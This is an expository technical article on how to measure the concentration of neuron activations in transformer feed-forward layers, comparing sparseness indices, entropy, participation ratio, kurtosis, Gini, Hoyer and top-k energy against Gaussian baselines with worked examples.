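# Measuring how concentrated or spread out neuron activations are in transformer layers

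## Neurons, layers and what is being measured

Each layer of a large language model computes a long list of numbers for every piece of text the model processes. Some lists have a handful of large entries and thousands near zero, while in others most entries are similar in size. Measures of activation concentration quantify this difference. Some come from neuroscience, where experimenters wanted to know how many brain cells respond to a given sight or sound, and others come from physics and economics. Researchers apply them to language models to compare layers, look for neurons with specialised roles, and find arithmetic that a computer can skip.

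A list of activations can be concentrated for at least two reasons. The network may have many specialised neurons, only a few of which respond strongly to the given input, or it may have a few neurons whose activations are large for every input. A statistic computed on one list cannot distinguish these cases.

Terminology varies. "Sparse", "peaked", "localised" and "focused" all describe concentrated activity, while "dense", "flat" and "delocalised" describe activity that many neurons share. Some authors define these terms more strictly. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, a study of motion vision, uses "local" for a code with a single active neuron, "dense" for one in which every neuron is always active, and "sparse" for anything in between. Scores also differ in direction. As activity becomes more concentrated, sparseness indices rise and activation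 flatness, an entropy-like score from work on multilingual models, falls.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what follows as a series of additions to this vector, with the running total called the residual stream. In each layer, an attention block first adds information from other token positions, and then a feed-forward network (FFN), which processes each position separately, adds its output.

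The FFN, which many papers call the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works in three steps. A linear map turns the residual-stream vector into a longer one, typically four times as long. A nonlinear function then changes each coordinate of the longer vector separately. A second linear map returns the result to the original length. Here, a neuron is one coordinate of the longer vector, and its activation is the value of that coordinate just before the second linear map.

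Each neuron also has a fixed output vector, and the FFN's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. A neuron with a modest activation and a long output vector can therefore change the residual stream more than a neuron with a large activation and a short vector, so activation alone doesn't measure a neuron's importance.

Recent models mostly use a variant with an extra map. According to Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, current architectures have largely converged on a gated FFN, in which two linear maps stretch the same input side by side. This gives every neuron two numbers, a gate value g and a linear value u. Only the gate value goes through the nonlinear function, and the FFN then multiplies the two:

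activation = Swish(g) × u

A gated linear unit that uses Swish, one of the nonlinear functions described below, is called SwiGLU. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) list Llama and OLMo among the models that use SwiGLU, while Gemma uses GEGLU, which has a function called GELU instead of Swish.

### Which vector to measure

An experimenter can record four different vectors at each layer, and a concentration measure will return a number for any of them.

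| Vector | Length | Does each coordinate have a role of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the nonlinear function | Long | Yes |
| After it (the activations) | Long | Yes |
| FFN output | Short | Not by design |
| Residual stream | Short | Not by design |

The last column is based on a thought experiment in which we rotate the residual stream of a trained transformer, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to compensate. The model's behaviour stays the same, but every coordinate changes. A rotation can turn (2, 0, 0, 0), which is as concentrated as a vector can be, into (1, 1, 1, 1), which is perfectly flat but has the same length and carries the same information. This doesn't work inside the FFN, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the coordinates first would change the result. Elhage and colleagues say that a vector like the one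 inside the FFN has a privileged basis, and they warn that looking at the "neurons" of a vector without one does not really make sense.

In practice, the residual stream does not fully match the theory, because a few of its coordinates, called outlier dimensions, consistently take extreme values. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) discusses these dimensions.

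The choice of vector can matter a great deal. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of coordinates that lets Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to singular and plural subjects while every other coordinate stays at its average value. The sets of FFN activations they found were about 100 times smaller than the sets of FFN output coordinates. They suspect the privileged basis is the reason. Their result concerns how few coordinates affect one behaviour rather than how few are large, but it is a good argument for measuring the activations where possible.

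Papers also differ in which coordinates they call "neurons". *CSP-Atlas* (2026) uses the word for the 2,048 coordinates of the FFN output in a model trained on Python code. This is more defensible there than in other models, because the architecture makes most of those outputs exactly zero. Still, its count of active "neurons" is not directly comparable with a count from another model's long vector.

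### What the nonlinear function does to small values

Three functions account for most of the models in this literature. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. Swish, also called SiLU, divides x by 1 + e^(−x). GELU and Swish are smooth approximations to ReLU. Each falls short of it by the same amount at x and at −x, but only for negative inputs does the gap turn an exact zero into some other number:

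| Input | ReLU | GELU | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.048 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

ReLU outputs exactly zero for every negative input. GELU and Swish output small negative values instead, and they reach exactly zero only at an input of zero, apart from rounding in the far negative tail. Active neurons can therefore be counted directly in a ReLU model, but counting them in a GELU or Swish model requires choosing a threshold.

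SwiGLU activations can be large in either direction. A gate value of −3 looks nearly closed, but if the linear value is 10, the activation is −1.42. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in the final layer of OLMo-7B that had a positive gate value and a negative linear value, and therefore a negative activation, in 67.7 per cent of cases. Firing rates are never negative, so a measure built for them has to be applied to the absolute values or squares of these activations.

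Some designs make activations exactly zero. Cetin and colleagues put ReLU back into the gate, so when the gate is zero, the neuron's activation is zero whatever the linear value. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) goes further in a small five-layer model, keeping only a fixed number of the largest values after ReLU and setting the rest to zero. Because the designers set the maximum number of active neurons in that model, a low count doesn't show anything about language.

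### Two ways to read the same table

Suppose an experimenter runs many inputs through a model and records one layer's activations in a table, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Each row shows how unevenly the neurons share the activity for one input, which is called population concentration. Each column shows how unevenly one neuron spreads its activity over the inputs, which is called lifetime concentration. A neuron with high lifetime concentration is selective.

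One formula serves for both. Its core is the activity fraction of the neuroscientists Treves and Rolls. For n values r₁ to rₙ, taken from either a row or a column,

a = (Σ|rᵢ| / n)² ÷ (Σrᵢ² / n)

which is the square of the average size divided by the average square. If k of the n values are equal and the rest are zero, a is exactly k/n, hence the name. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* lists its attractions: it works for on-off neurons and for graded ones, and it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. Low values of a mean concentrated activity, which many people find backwards. Vinje and Gallant turned the scale round and stretched it to run from 0 (flat) to 1 (a single active value):

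S = (1 − a) ÷ (1 − 1/n)

For the row (4, 2, 1, 1), the average is 2, whose square is 4, and the average square is 22/4 = 5.5, so a = 0.73 and S = 0.36. Doubling every entry does not change S. Adding 4 to every entry gives (8, 6, 5, 5) and lowers S to 0.05, although the differences between the neurons stay the same. *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, by Berkes, White and Fiser, points out both properties and includes the absolute values in its formula. The absolute values matter for gated models. For (4, −4, 0, 0), S is 0.67 with them, but without them the entries would sum to zero and S would be 1.33, above its maximum of 1.

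Weak background activity can also lower S sharply. A neuron that responds with 10 to one of a hundred inputs and with 0 to the others has S = 1. If it instead responds with 1 to the other ninety-nine, S falls to 0.41, even though the neuron is still ten times more active for its preferred input than for any other. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014), on recordings from the human medial temporal lobe, makes this objection with its own constructed counterexample. GELU and Swish leave this kind of weak activity, so the same degree of preference can score lower in a GELU model than in a ReLU one.

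Whether a value of S is high depends on the baseline. *Creative destruction* gives a = 0.64 for Gaussian numbers, so S is about 0.36 for a long vector of them with no special structure. Applying ReLU to the same numbers raises S to about 0.68 without any training.

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas*, found that sparseness fell sharply when they trained AlexNet, an image classifier, with the sigmoid function instead of ReLU. The sigmoid squeezes every input into the range from 0 to 1. Some of the drop is probably arithmetic, because the sigmoid returns 0.5 for an input of zero, and this offset in every neuron lowers S.

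High sparseness is not a sign of a better code. Berkes and colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of 15 ferrets and found that both population and lifetime sparseness fell as the animals grew up and gained visual experience. In three rats, both measures rose as the anaesthetic got deeper.

### Same rows, different neurons

Two small tables show why the direction of reading matters. In Table A, each neuron fires (takes a nonzero value) for a different input.

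| Table A | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In Table B neuron 1 fires for everything.

| Table B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

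Every row of both tables holds a single 1 and three zeros, so a = 1/4 and S = 1 for every row, the maximum population concentration. Lifetime S, computed down each column, is 1 for every neuron in Table A. In Table B it is 0 for neuron 1 and undefined for the other three, because the formula divides zero by zero. Only Table A contains selective neurons, and averaging the row scores would not reveal this, however many rows were included.

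The order of averaging also affects the result. Averaging the activations over inputs first turns Table A into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), with S = 0, but leaves Table B at S = 1. So a study that pools activations over a whole document before measuring concentration measures something different from one that scores each token and then averages the scores.

Berkes and colleagues state that average lifetime and population sparseness are the same when the units are statistically independent, but the neurons also need to have similar distributions of activity. If we replace the zeros in Table B with a constant 0.1, no neuron ever varies, so all four are independent, yet population S is 0.79 and lifetime S is 0. For their population measure, Berkes and colleagues divide each unit's firing rate by its own typical size. Doing the same here turns every row into (1, 1, 1, 1), with S = 0. The division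 removes the effect of neurons that are large whatever the input. Population S then depends on which neurons are large relative to their own typical size, rather than which are large in absolute terms.

Lifetime and population sparseness also give different results in real recordings, but the contrast is smaller. Reilly, Goodwin and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, played 519 mouse calls and artificial copies of them to mice while recording 46 cells in the auditory cortex. Median lifetime sparseness was 0.43 for the real calls and 0.40 for the copies, a small but statistically significant difference. Median population sparseness was 0.63 for the real calls and 0.62 for the copies, which was not a significant difference. The analysis included only cells that responded to the sounds, and they came from six animals,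 so the population figures can be used to compare the two sets of calls but not to describe the cortex.

In the opposite of Table B, every neuron is selective, but all for the same thing. Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012), in *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, trained 256 model neurons on photographs, each learning independently. Each neuron responded sparsely, but most learned similar features, so their responses rose and fell together. In the extreme case, the table would have one full row and three empty ones, so lifetime S would be 1 for every neuron and population S would be 0 for the only input that gets a response. When the neurons could inhibit one another during training, the population responded to a much wider range of features.

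## Entropy, participation ratio and kurtosis

Many studies of language models report concentration as an effective number of neurons. If that number is 400 for some token in a layer of 3,072 neurons, the activity is as concentrated as if 400 neurons were equally active and the rest were inactive. Entropy, the participation ratio and kurtosis can all be converted to an effective number, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give the largest activations.

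### Turning activations into shares

The starting point is each neuron's share of the layer's energy, meaning the sum of its squared activations. For activations a₁ to a_d,

pᵢ = aᵢ² ÷ Σaⱼ²

The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so formulas for probabilities apply to them. Squaring removes the signs of SwiGLU activations, and dividing by the total removes their overall scale.

For example, a layer of eight neurons might have activations (3, −2, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0). The squares add up to 16, so the first neuron's share of the total is 9/16, the second's is 4/16, three neurons have 1/16 each and the other three have 0.

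Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where a share of zero contributes zero. H is 0 when one neuron holds all the energy and ln d when all d neurons have equal shares. In the example it is 0.32 + 0.35 + 0.52 = 1.19. Its exponential, e^H, is the effective number of neurons, here 3.29.

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is the sum of the squared shares, and the participation ratio (PR) is its reciprocal:

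PR = 1 ÷ Σpᵢ² = (Σaᵢ²)² ÷ Σaᵢ⁴

The fourth powers in the example add up to 81 + 16 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 100, so PR = 256/100 = 2.56.

Both e^H and PR equal k when k neurons are equally active and the rest are silent. Each active neuron then has a share of 1/k, so H is ln k and e^H is k. The squared shares sum to k × 1/k² = 1/k, and PR is the reciprocal of that sum, so it is also k.

Physicists use these formulas to describe how widely a quantum state spreads over a set of basis states, as in *Realistic many-body quantum systems vs full random matrices* (Torres-Herrera, Karp and colleagues, 2016). *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) applies them to the FFNs of Polish language models to detect whether a model recognises a name.

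A published PR is hard to interpret without its formula because definitions differ. Some authors compute shares from absolute values instead of squares. The absolute values in the example add up to 8, so the shares are 3/8, 2/8 and three of 1/8, and the reciprocal of their summed squares is 4 instead of 2.56. This version is the activity fraction of Treves and Rolls multiplied by the number of neurons. *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fernández, Jiménez-Cordero and Paris, 2026) defines the "participation ratio" as the sum of absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of squares. For the example, this gives 8/4 = 2, the square root of the result with absolute shares.

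### Kurtosis is the participation ratio in disguise

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a set of values are. With m as the mean of the d activations, it is

K = [Σ(aᵢ − m)⁴ ÷ d] ÷ [Σ(aᵢ − m)² ÷ d]²

If the mean is zero, m drops out and the factors of d combine to leave

K = d × Σaᵢ⁴ ÷ (Σaᵢ²)² = d × IPR

and therefore PR = d/K. The example was chosen to have a mean of exactly zero, so its kurtosis is 8 × 100/256 = 3.125, and 8/3.125 gives back the PR of 2.56. Excess kurtosis, which some software reports by default, needs its 3 added back before this conversion.

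The identity explains why kurtosis depends on width. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) use kurtosis to look for outlier dimensions in the residual stream and calculate that a vector with one dominant coordinate has a kurtosis of order d. Such a vector has a PR close to 1 at any width. A kurtosis of 500 corresponds to a PR of 2 in a vector of 1,000 coordinates and 20 in a vector of 10,000.

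Kaul and colleagues subtract the mean, while Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues (2015), in *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy*, list kurtosis without that step, which makes it equal to d × IPR for any vector. The choice hardly matters for activations that are balanced around zero, but it matters for ReLU activations, which are never negative. Suppose that some fraction of a layer's neurons have an activation of 1 and the others have 0:

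| Neurons firing | Kurtosis without centring (d × IPR) | Kurtosis with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 98.0 |
| 10% | 10 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 8.1 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 98.0 |

Centred kurtosis is the same for a layer in which 1 per cent of neurons fire and one in which 99 per cent do. After the mean is subtracted, the few inactive neurons in the second layer are as far from the rest as the few active neurons in the first. High centred kurtosis therefore indicates that a few neurons differ from the rest, but these may be unusually inactive. For mostly positive activations, the participation ratio or uncentred kurtosis is a safer measure of concentration.

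### One family of effective numbers

The exponential of entropy and PR belong to a family named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. For an order α, the effective number is

N_α = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α))

and its logarithm is the Rényi entropy of order α. If k shares equal 1/k, the sum is k^(1−α) and N_α is k, whatever the order. With unequal shares, the order determines how much the largest ones count:

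- Order 0 gives the number of non-zero neurons, because any positive share raised to the power 0 is 1.
- Order 1 gives e^H. The formula itself breaks down there, but its limit as α approaches 1 is the exponential of Shannon entropy.
- Order 2 gives PR.
- Infinite order gives 1 divided by the largest share, and the other neurons' shares have no separate effect.

The effective number never increases with the order. It stays constant only if all the non-zero shares are equal, as Fernández and colleagues show for a rescaled version of the family. In the example, it falls from 5 at order 0 to 3.29, 2.56 and then 16/9 ≈ 1.78.

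Doubling the largest activation, from 3 to 6, has these effects:

| Measure | Largest activation 3 | Largest activation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of non-zero neurons | 5 | 5 |
| Entropy H | 1.19 | 0.63 |
| e^H | 3.29 | 1.88 |
| IPR | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| PR | 2.56 | 1.41 |
| 1 ÷ largest share | 1.78 | 1.19 |
| Kurtosis without centring | 3.13 | 5.69 |
| Kurtosis with centring | 3.13 | 4.75 |

IPR and uncentred kurtosis change most, both rising by 82 per cent. PR falls by 45 per cent and e^H by 43 per cent. The infinite-order number falls by only 33 per cent because it was already close to 1, its lowest possible value. The two kurtosis values now differ because the larger activation has shifted the mean away from zero.

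Eight neurons are too few to show how far the orders can diverge. The next table applies them to layers of 1,000 neurons:

| Layer of 1,000 neurons | Order 0 | e^H | PR | 1 ÷ largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All equal except one, which is 10 times larger | 1,000 | 723 | 110 | 11 |
| Ten equal, the rest zero | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten equal, the rest at 1/20 of their size | 1,000 | 41 | 16 | 12.5 |

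A single large neuron with 9 per cent of the energy reduces PR by almost nine tenths and e^H by just over a quarter. Weak background activity quadruples e^H but raises PR by only about half. GELU and Swish leave small non-zero values where ReLU leaves zeros, so PR is better for comparing models with different activation functions, but entropy is less sensitive to a single extreme value. Brzezinka limits the effect of such values by winsorising, which here means lowering values above the 99th percentile to that percentile before computing the shares.

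Reporting both e^H and PR takes little extra computation, and comparing them can help identify which neurons changed. If e^H drops while PR barely changes, the change is probably among the weakly active neurons. If PR drops much more than e^H, the activations of a few of the most active neurons have probably grown.

### What a layer with no special structure scores

In a layer of 3,072 neurons, independent Gaussian activations would have an effective number of about 1,000, so a value of 1,000 does not show that two thirds of the layer is idle.

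For a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average square is σ² and the average fourth power is 3σ⁴. Over d neurons the squares add up to about dσ² and the fourth powers to about 3dσ⁴, so

PR ≈ (dσ²)² ÷ (3dσ⁴) = d/3

which corresponds to a kurtosis of 3. *Nonequilibrium quantum states emerging from flippable spins in random networks* (2025) gives a slightly more exact form for the order-2 entropy, equivalent to an effective number of (d + 2)/3. The correction is negligible for a layer with thousands of neurons.

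For entropy, Torres-Herrera and colleagues replace the sum over coordinates with an integral over the Gaussian curve. Each share is approximately z²/d, where z is a standard Gaussian number, so

H ≈ ln d − average of (z² ln z²)

The average is 2 − ln 2 − γ, or about 0.73, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, so e^H ≈ d × e^(−0.73) ≈ 0.48d. A Gaussian layer of 3,072 neurons has a PR of about 1,024 and an e^H of about 1,480. Both measures reach 3,072 only if all the activations have the same size.

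These baselines suit the values before the nonlinear function better than the activations after it. If ReLU sets half of the Gaussian values to zero, the effective number halves at every order. In a gated FFN, multiplying by a second independent Gaussian value concentrates the activity further:

| Values in the layer | Kurtosis without centring | PR | e^H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 0.33d | 0.48d |
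| Gaussian, then ReLU | 6 | 0.17d | 0.24d |
| Gaussian, then ReLU, times another Gaussian | 18 | 0.06d | 0.12d |

With a ReLU gate, the participation ratio can be as low as one eighteenth of the layer's width without any training or specialisation. A Swish gate has no single baseline because its shape depends on the scale of its input, so the best reference is a simulation with gate and linear values of realistic size.

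A few neurons with larger activations than the rest on every kind of input can also push PR far below the baseline. Suppose activations are independent Gaussian draws across neurons and inputs, but 1 per cent of the neurons have a standard deviation ten times that of the rest. The kurtosis of a typical vector is then 3 × 100.99/1.99² ≈ 77, and PR in a wide layer falls from d/3 to about d/77. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, that is a drop from 1,024 to about 40. Dividing each neuron's activation by its typical size, as Berkes and colleagues did, would restore the baseline.

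Comparisons between models of different widths also need normalisation. Fernández and colleagues use the score 1 − H_α/ln d, where H_α is the Rényi entropy. At any width, the score is 0 when all shares are equal and 1 when only one share is non-zero. They designed it for quantities that describe how a network's hidden neurons respond to small changes in its input, but the formula works for any shares. The score's Gaussian baseline still changes with width. At order 2, with squared shares, a Gaussian vector scores ln 3 ÷ ln d, which is 0.137 for 3,072 neurons and 0.115 for 14,336. Dividing PR by d gives one third in both cases, so this simpler ratio is better for judging a layer against the Gaussian baseline.

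### Counting directions of variation

Researchers also apply the entropy and PR formulas to something quite different. They record a layer's vectors for many tokens, subtract the average vector and compute the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁ to λ_d, are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. Replacing each neuron's share with λᵢ ÷ Σλⱼ gives

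PR = (Σλᵢ)² ÷ Σλᵢ²

This is an effective number of directions in which the vectors vary. The entropy of the same shares is called spectral entropy. Effective rank is the exponential of a closely related entropy, usually computed from singular values. These are square roots of eigenvalues when the matrix holds centred data. Brzezinka uses the names differently, calling the entropy of a single activation vector "spectral entropy", although no eigenvalues are involved, and treating effective rank as a separate measure.

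The number of directions and the number of active neurons can be very different. If every token's vector is some multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1), all four neurons are equally active for each token, so PR per token is 4. The vectors vary along only one direction, however, so the covariance PR is 1. In Table A above, where each of four neurons fires for a different input, PR per input is 1 but the covariance PR is 3. (It is 3 rather than 4 because subtracting the average removes one direction.)

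The covariance PR also has a different baseline. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes for the residual stream that it equals the full width d when the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 when all the variance lies along one line. Independent Gaussian neurons with equal variances therefore have a covariance PR of d, although the PR of each vector is only d/3. The measured value gets close to d only when there are many more tokens than neurons. With N tokens, the expected value is roughly d ÷ (1 + d/N), which is half the width when N = d and 91 per cent of it when N is ten times d.

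Rotating the coordinates does not change the eigenvalues, so the covariance version makes sense even for vectors without a privileged basis, such as those in the residual stream, but it contains no information about individual neurons.

### Eigenvalues inside the FFN

In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) track these eigenvalues inside FFNs during training. Most of their experiments use versions of GPT-2 with 125 million parameters, trained on 2.1 billion tokens of Python code. At regular intervals, they pool all the tokens in a batch and compute one covariance matrix just before the nonlinear function and another just after it. They compare the two matrices' spectral entropy, PR and how much variance lies in the leading directions. They also measure how much the nonlinear function changes the spectrum.

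In standard GPT-2, both spectral entropy and PR are higher after the nonlinear function than before it. Jha and Reagen describe this as the function putting variance back into directions that were barely in use. This is compatible with the finding that ReLU halves the effective number of active neurons, because fewer neurons can be active for each token while the tokens as a group vary in more directions. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1), (2, −2), (−1, 1) and (−2, 2) for four tokens. The two inputs are equal in magnitude for every token, so PR per token is 2, and all the variation lies along one line, so the covariance PR is 1. ReLU turns the vectors into (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). PR per token falls to 1, while the covariance PR rises to 1.2.

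The largest differences in the study come from the position of layer normalisation, a step that rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. Models can apply it before each attention block or FFN (PreLN) or after adding the block's output to the residual stream (PostLN). The table gives the median PR after the nonlinear function across the model's 12 layers:

| FFN width | PreLN | PostLN |
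|---|---|---|
| 768 | 292 | 95 |
| 3,072 | 1,002 | 240 |
| 6,144 | 1,822 | 71 |

With PreLN, the effective number of directions grows with FFN width and stays at roughly 30 to 38 per cent of it. With PostLN, the number is lower in the widest FFN than in the narrowest. The PreLN value of 1,002 describes a covariance matrix, so the appropriate reference is the full 3,072. By that measure, the variance is spread much less evenly than in an unstructured layer. The value is close to one third of 3,072, the Gaussian baseline for a single vector, only by coincidence. The layers also differ a good deal, with a median absolute deviation of 354 around 1,002.

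Jha and Reagen also report that these measures predict how well a model performs. Across training checkpoints, validation loss is lower when spectral entropy or PR before the nonlinear function is higher, with a correlation of at least 0.97 in magnitude for both measures at every width. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because loss falls steadily during training and any quantity that rises steadily will correlate with it. Correlations are also high in most designs when they compare final scores across eight FFN widths, but a wider FFN has more parameters, which could separately improve the model's predictions and raise PR.

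In their comparison of ways to constrain FFN weights, a higher effective number of directions evidently does not guarantee a better model. In models without layer normalisation, hyperspherical normalisation raises PR above 600, while spectral normalisation leaves it near 200. Yet the model with spectral normalisation predicts text better, with a perplexity of 3.000 against 3.122 (lower is better). Jha and Reagen attribute this to a few leading directions that continue to dominate under hyperspherical normalisation.

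Pooling tokens also hides differences between positions in the text. When Jha and Reagen split the tokens by position, PR after the nonlinear function was up to 125 per cent higher for late tokens than for early ones in models with layer normalisation. Before the nonlinear function, the groups had nearly the same PR.

Computational shortcuts can also distort PR. Using only a tenth of the tokens changed the PR measured after the nonlinear function by 10 per cent, but using a quarter changed it by 34 per cent, so a larger sample did not reliably reduce the error. Methods that keep only the 512 largest eigenvalues were off by 54 to 95 per cent, partly because 512 eigenvalues can never give a PR above 512.

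Subtracting the average vector matters here as it does for kurtosis. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) compute a normalised entropy from the squared singular values of the residual stream, using a formula that does not subtract the average. In their standard 2-billion-parameter model, this entropy drops almost to zero in the middle layers, which they interpret as a collapse of the tokens' vectors into very few directions. Without centring, however, a large component common to all tokens can also make the entropy low, even if the tokens still differ from one another in many smaller ways. Repeating the calculation on centred vectors would separate these two explanations.

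## Gini index, Hoyer measure and share of the largest neurons

The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure how unequally activation is distributed across a layer's neurons. Like the Hoyer measure and top-k energy, it gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of an effective number of neurons. For all three, a higher score means more concentrated activation.

### Gini index

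The Lorenz curve plots the share of total absolute activation that comes from the weakest 10 per cent of neurons, the weakest 20 per cent, and so on. If all neurons are equally active, the curve is a straight diagonal line. Otherwise it falls below the diagonal. The Gini index is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal.

The activations (3, −2, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0) used above have sorted sizes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 8. The cumulative shares are 0, 0, 0, 1/8, 2/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 1. The area under the curve through these points is 0.234, so the Gini index is 1 − 2 × 0.234 = 0.53. Goswami, Murthy and Das (2016), in *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph*, add up the strips under the curve in the same way and arrive at the general formula

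G = 1 − 2 Σ (cₖ ÷ Σcⱼ) × (d − k + ½) ÷ d

where c₁ to c_d are the sorted absolute activations. The weight on each neuron depends only on its rank. The index is 0 when all neurons are equally active and, as *Low Rank Optimization for Efficient Deep Learning* (2023) notes, 1 − 1/d when only one is active. It also equals the average difference in size between two neurons picked at random, divided by twice the average size.

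### Hoyer measure

The Hoyer measure compares two ways of adding up a vector. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares. Their ratio L1/L2 is 1 if a single neuron is active and √d if all d neurons are equally active. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, rescaled the ratio so that these cases score 1 and 0:

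Hoyer = (√d − L1/L2) ÷ (√d − 1)

For the eight activations, L1 is 8 and L2 is 4, so the score is (2.83 − 2) ÷ 1.83 = 0.45.

The Hoyer measure is closely related to the activity fraction a of Treves and Rolls. Because L1/L2 equals √(a × d), the Hoyer measure equals (1 − √a) ÷ (1 − 1/√d), which is Vinje and Gallant's S with a and d replaced by their square roots. Both measures rise as a falls, so they always rank layers of the same width in the same order, and reporting both is redundant.

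As with S, the score can exceed 1 if the formula leaves out the absolute values and the activations have mixed signs. *Quick and Consistent Sparsity Estimation for Streaming Images with Noise* (2023) leaves them out, which is harmless in its application because it assumes that all entries of interest have the same sign.

A high score doesn't require any neuron to be near zero. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) says that the measure arguably captures skewness rather than sparsity.

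### Top-k energy

Top-k energy is the share of the sum of squared activations that comes from the largest k per cent of coordinates. It is the main measure in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to compare easy and hard tasks. In the eight-neuron example, the top 25 per cent of neurons hold 13/16, or 81 per cent, of the energy.

Top-k energy means little without k, since even a layer whose neurons are all equally active has a top-10% energy of 10 per cent. If k is a fixed number of neurons rather than a percentage, the score also depends on the layer's width. The ten largest neurons of such a layer hold 1 per cent of the energy if the layer has 1,000 neurons, but 0.1 per cent if it has 10,000.

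### Baselines for a layer with no special structure

In any wide layer, independent Gaussian activations give a Gini index of about 0.41, a Hoyer measure of about 0.20, a top-5% energy of about 28 per cent and a top-10% energy of about 44 per cent.

Let x and y be two independent Gaussian activations, and let m be the average of |x|, which is also the average of |y|. The larger of |x| and |y| equals (|x + y| + |x − y|) ÷ 2. Both x + y and x − y are Gaussian with a spread √2 times that of x, so the larger size averages √2 × m. The difference between the two sizes is twice the larger minus their sum, so it averages 2√2m − 2m. Dividing by 2m gives a Gini index of √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414.

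The Hoyer baseline can be calculated from the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian number, √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, and its average square, which is 1. For d neurons, L1 is then about 0.798d and L2 is about √d, so L1/L2 is about 0.798√d. The score approaches 1 − 0.798 = 0.202 as d grows, and is 0.206 at 3,072 neurons.

For top-k energy, let t be the size that a fraction k of standard Gaussian numbers exceed. Integrating z² over the two tails beyond t gives

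share of energy = k + 2t × φ(t)

where φ is the height of the Gaussian curve. For the top 5 per cent, t is 1.96 and the share is 0.05 + 0.229 = 0.279. For the top 10 per cent, t is 1.645 and the share is 0.10 + 0.339 = 0.439.

As with PR, the nonlinear function and the gate raise the baselines without any training:

| Values in the layer | Gini | Hoyer | Top-5% energy | Top-10% energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
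| Gaussian | 0.41 | 0.20 | 28% | 44% |
| Gaussian, then ReLU | 0.71 | 0.44 | 44% | 65% |
| Gaussian, then ReLU, times another Gaussian | 0.79 | 0.55 | 68% | 85% |

The value of 44 per cent appears twice because ReLU sets half the neurons to zero, so the top 5 per cent of the layer are also the top 10 per cent of the active neurons.

Jin and colleagues measure the residual stream at the final layer rather than FFN neurons, so the plain Gaussian row is the baseline for their results. Over four kinds of prompt given to Qwen2.5-1.5B, average top-5% energy ranged from 57 to 76 per cent and average top-10% energy from 67 to 82 per cent, all far above the baselines of 28 and 44 per cent. They also report an "effective rank", defined as e^H ÷ d, of 0.60 to 0.68 for these prompts. These values can't match that definition, because a vector with two thirds of its energy in a tenth of its coordinates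 has an e^H of at most 0.39d. They would fit H ÷ ln d instead.

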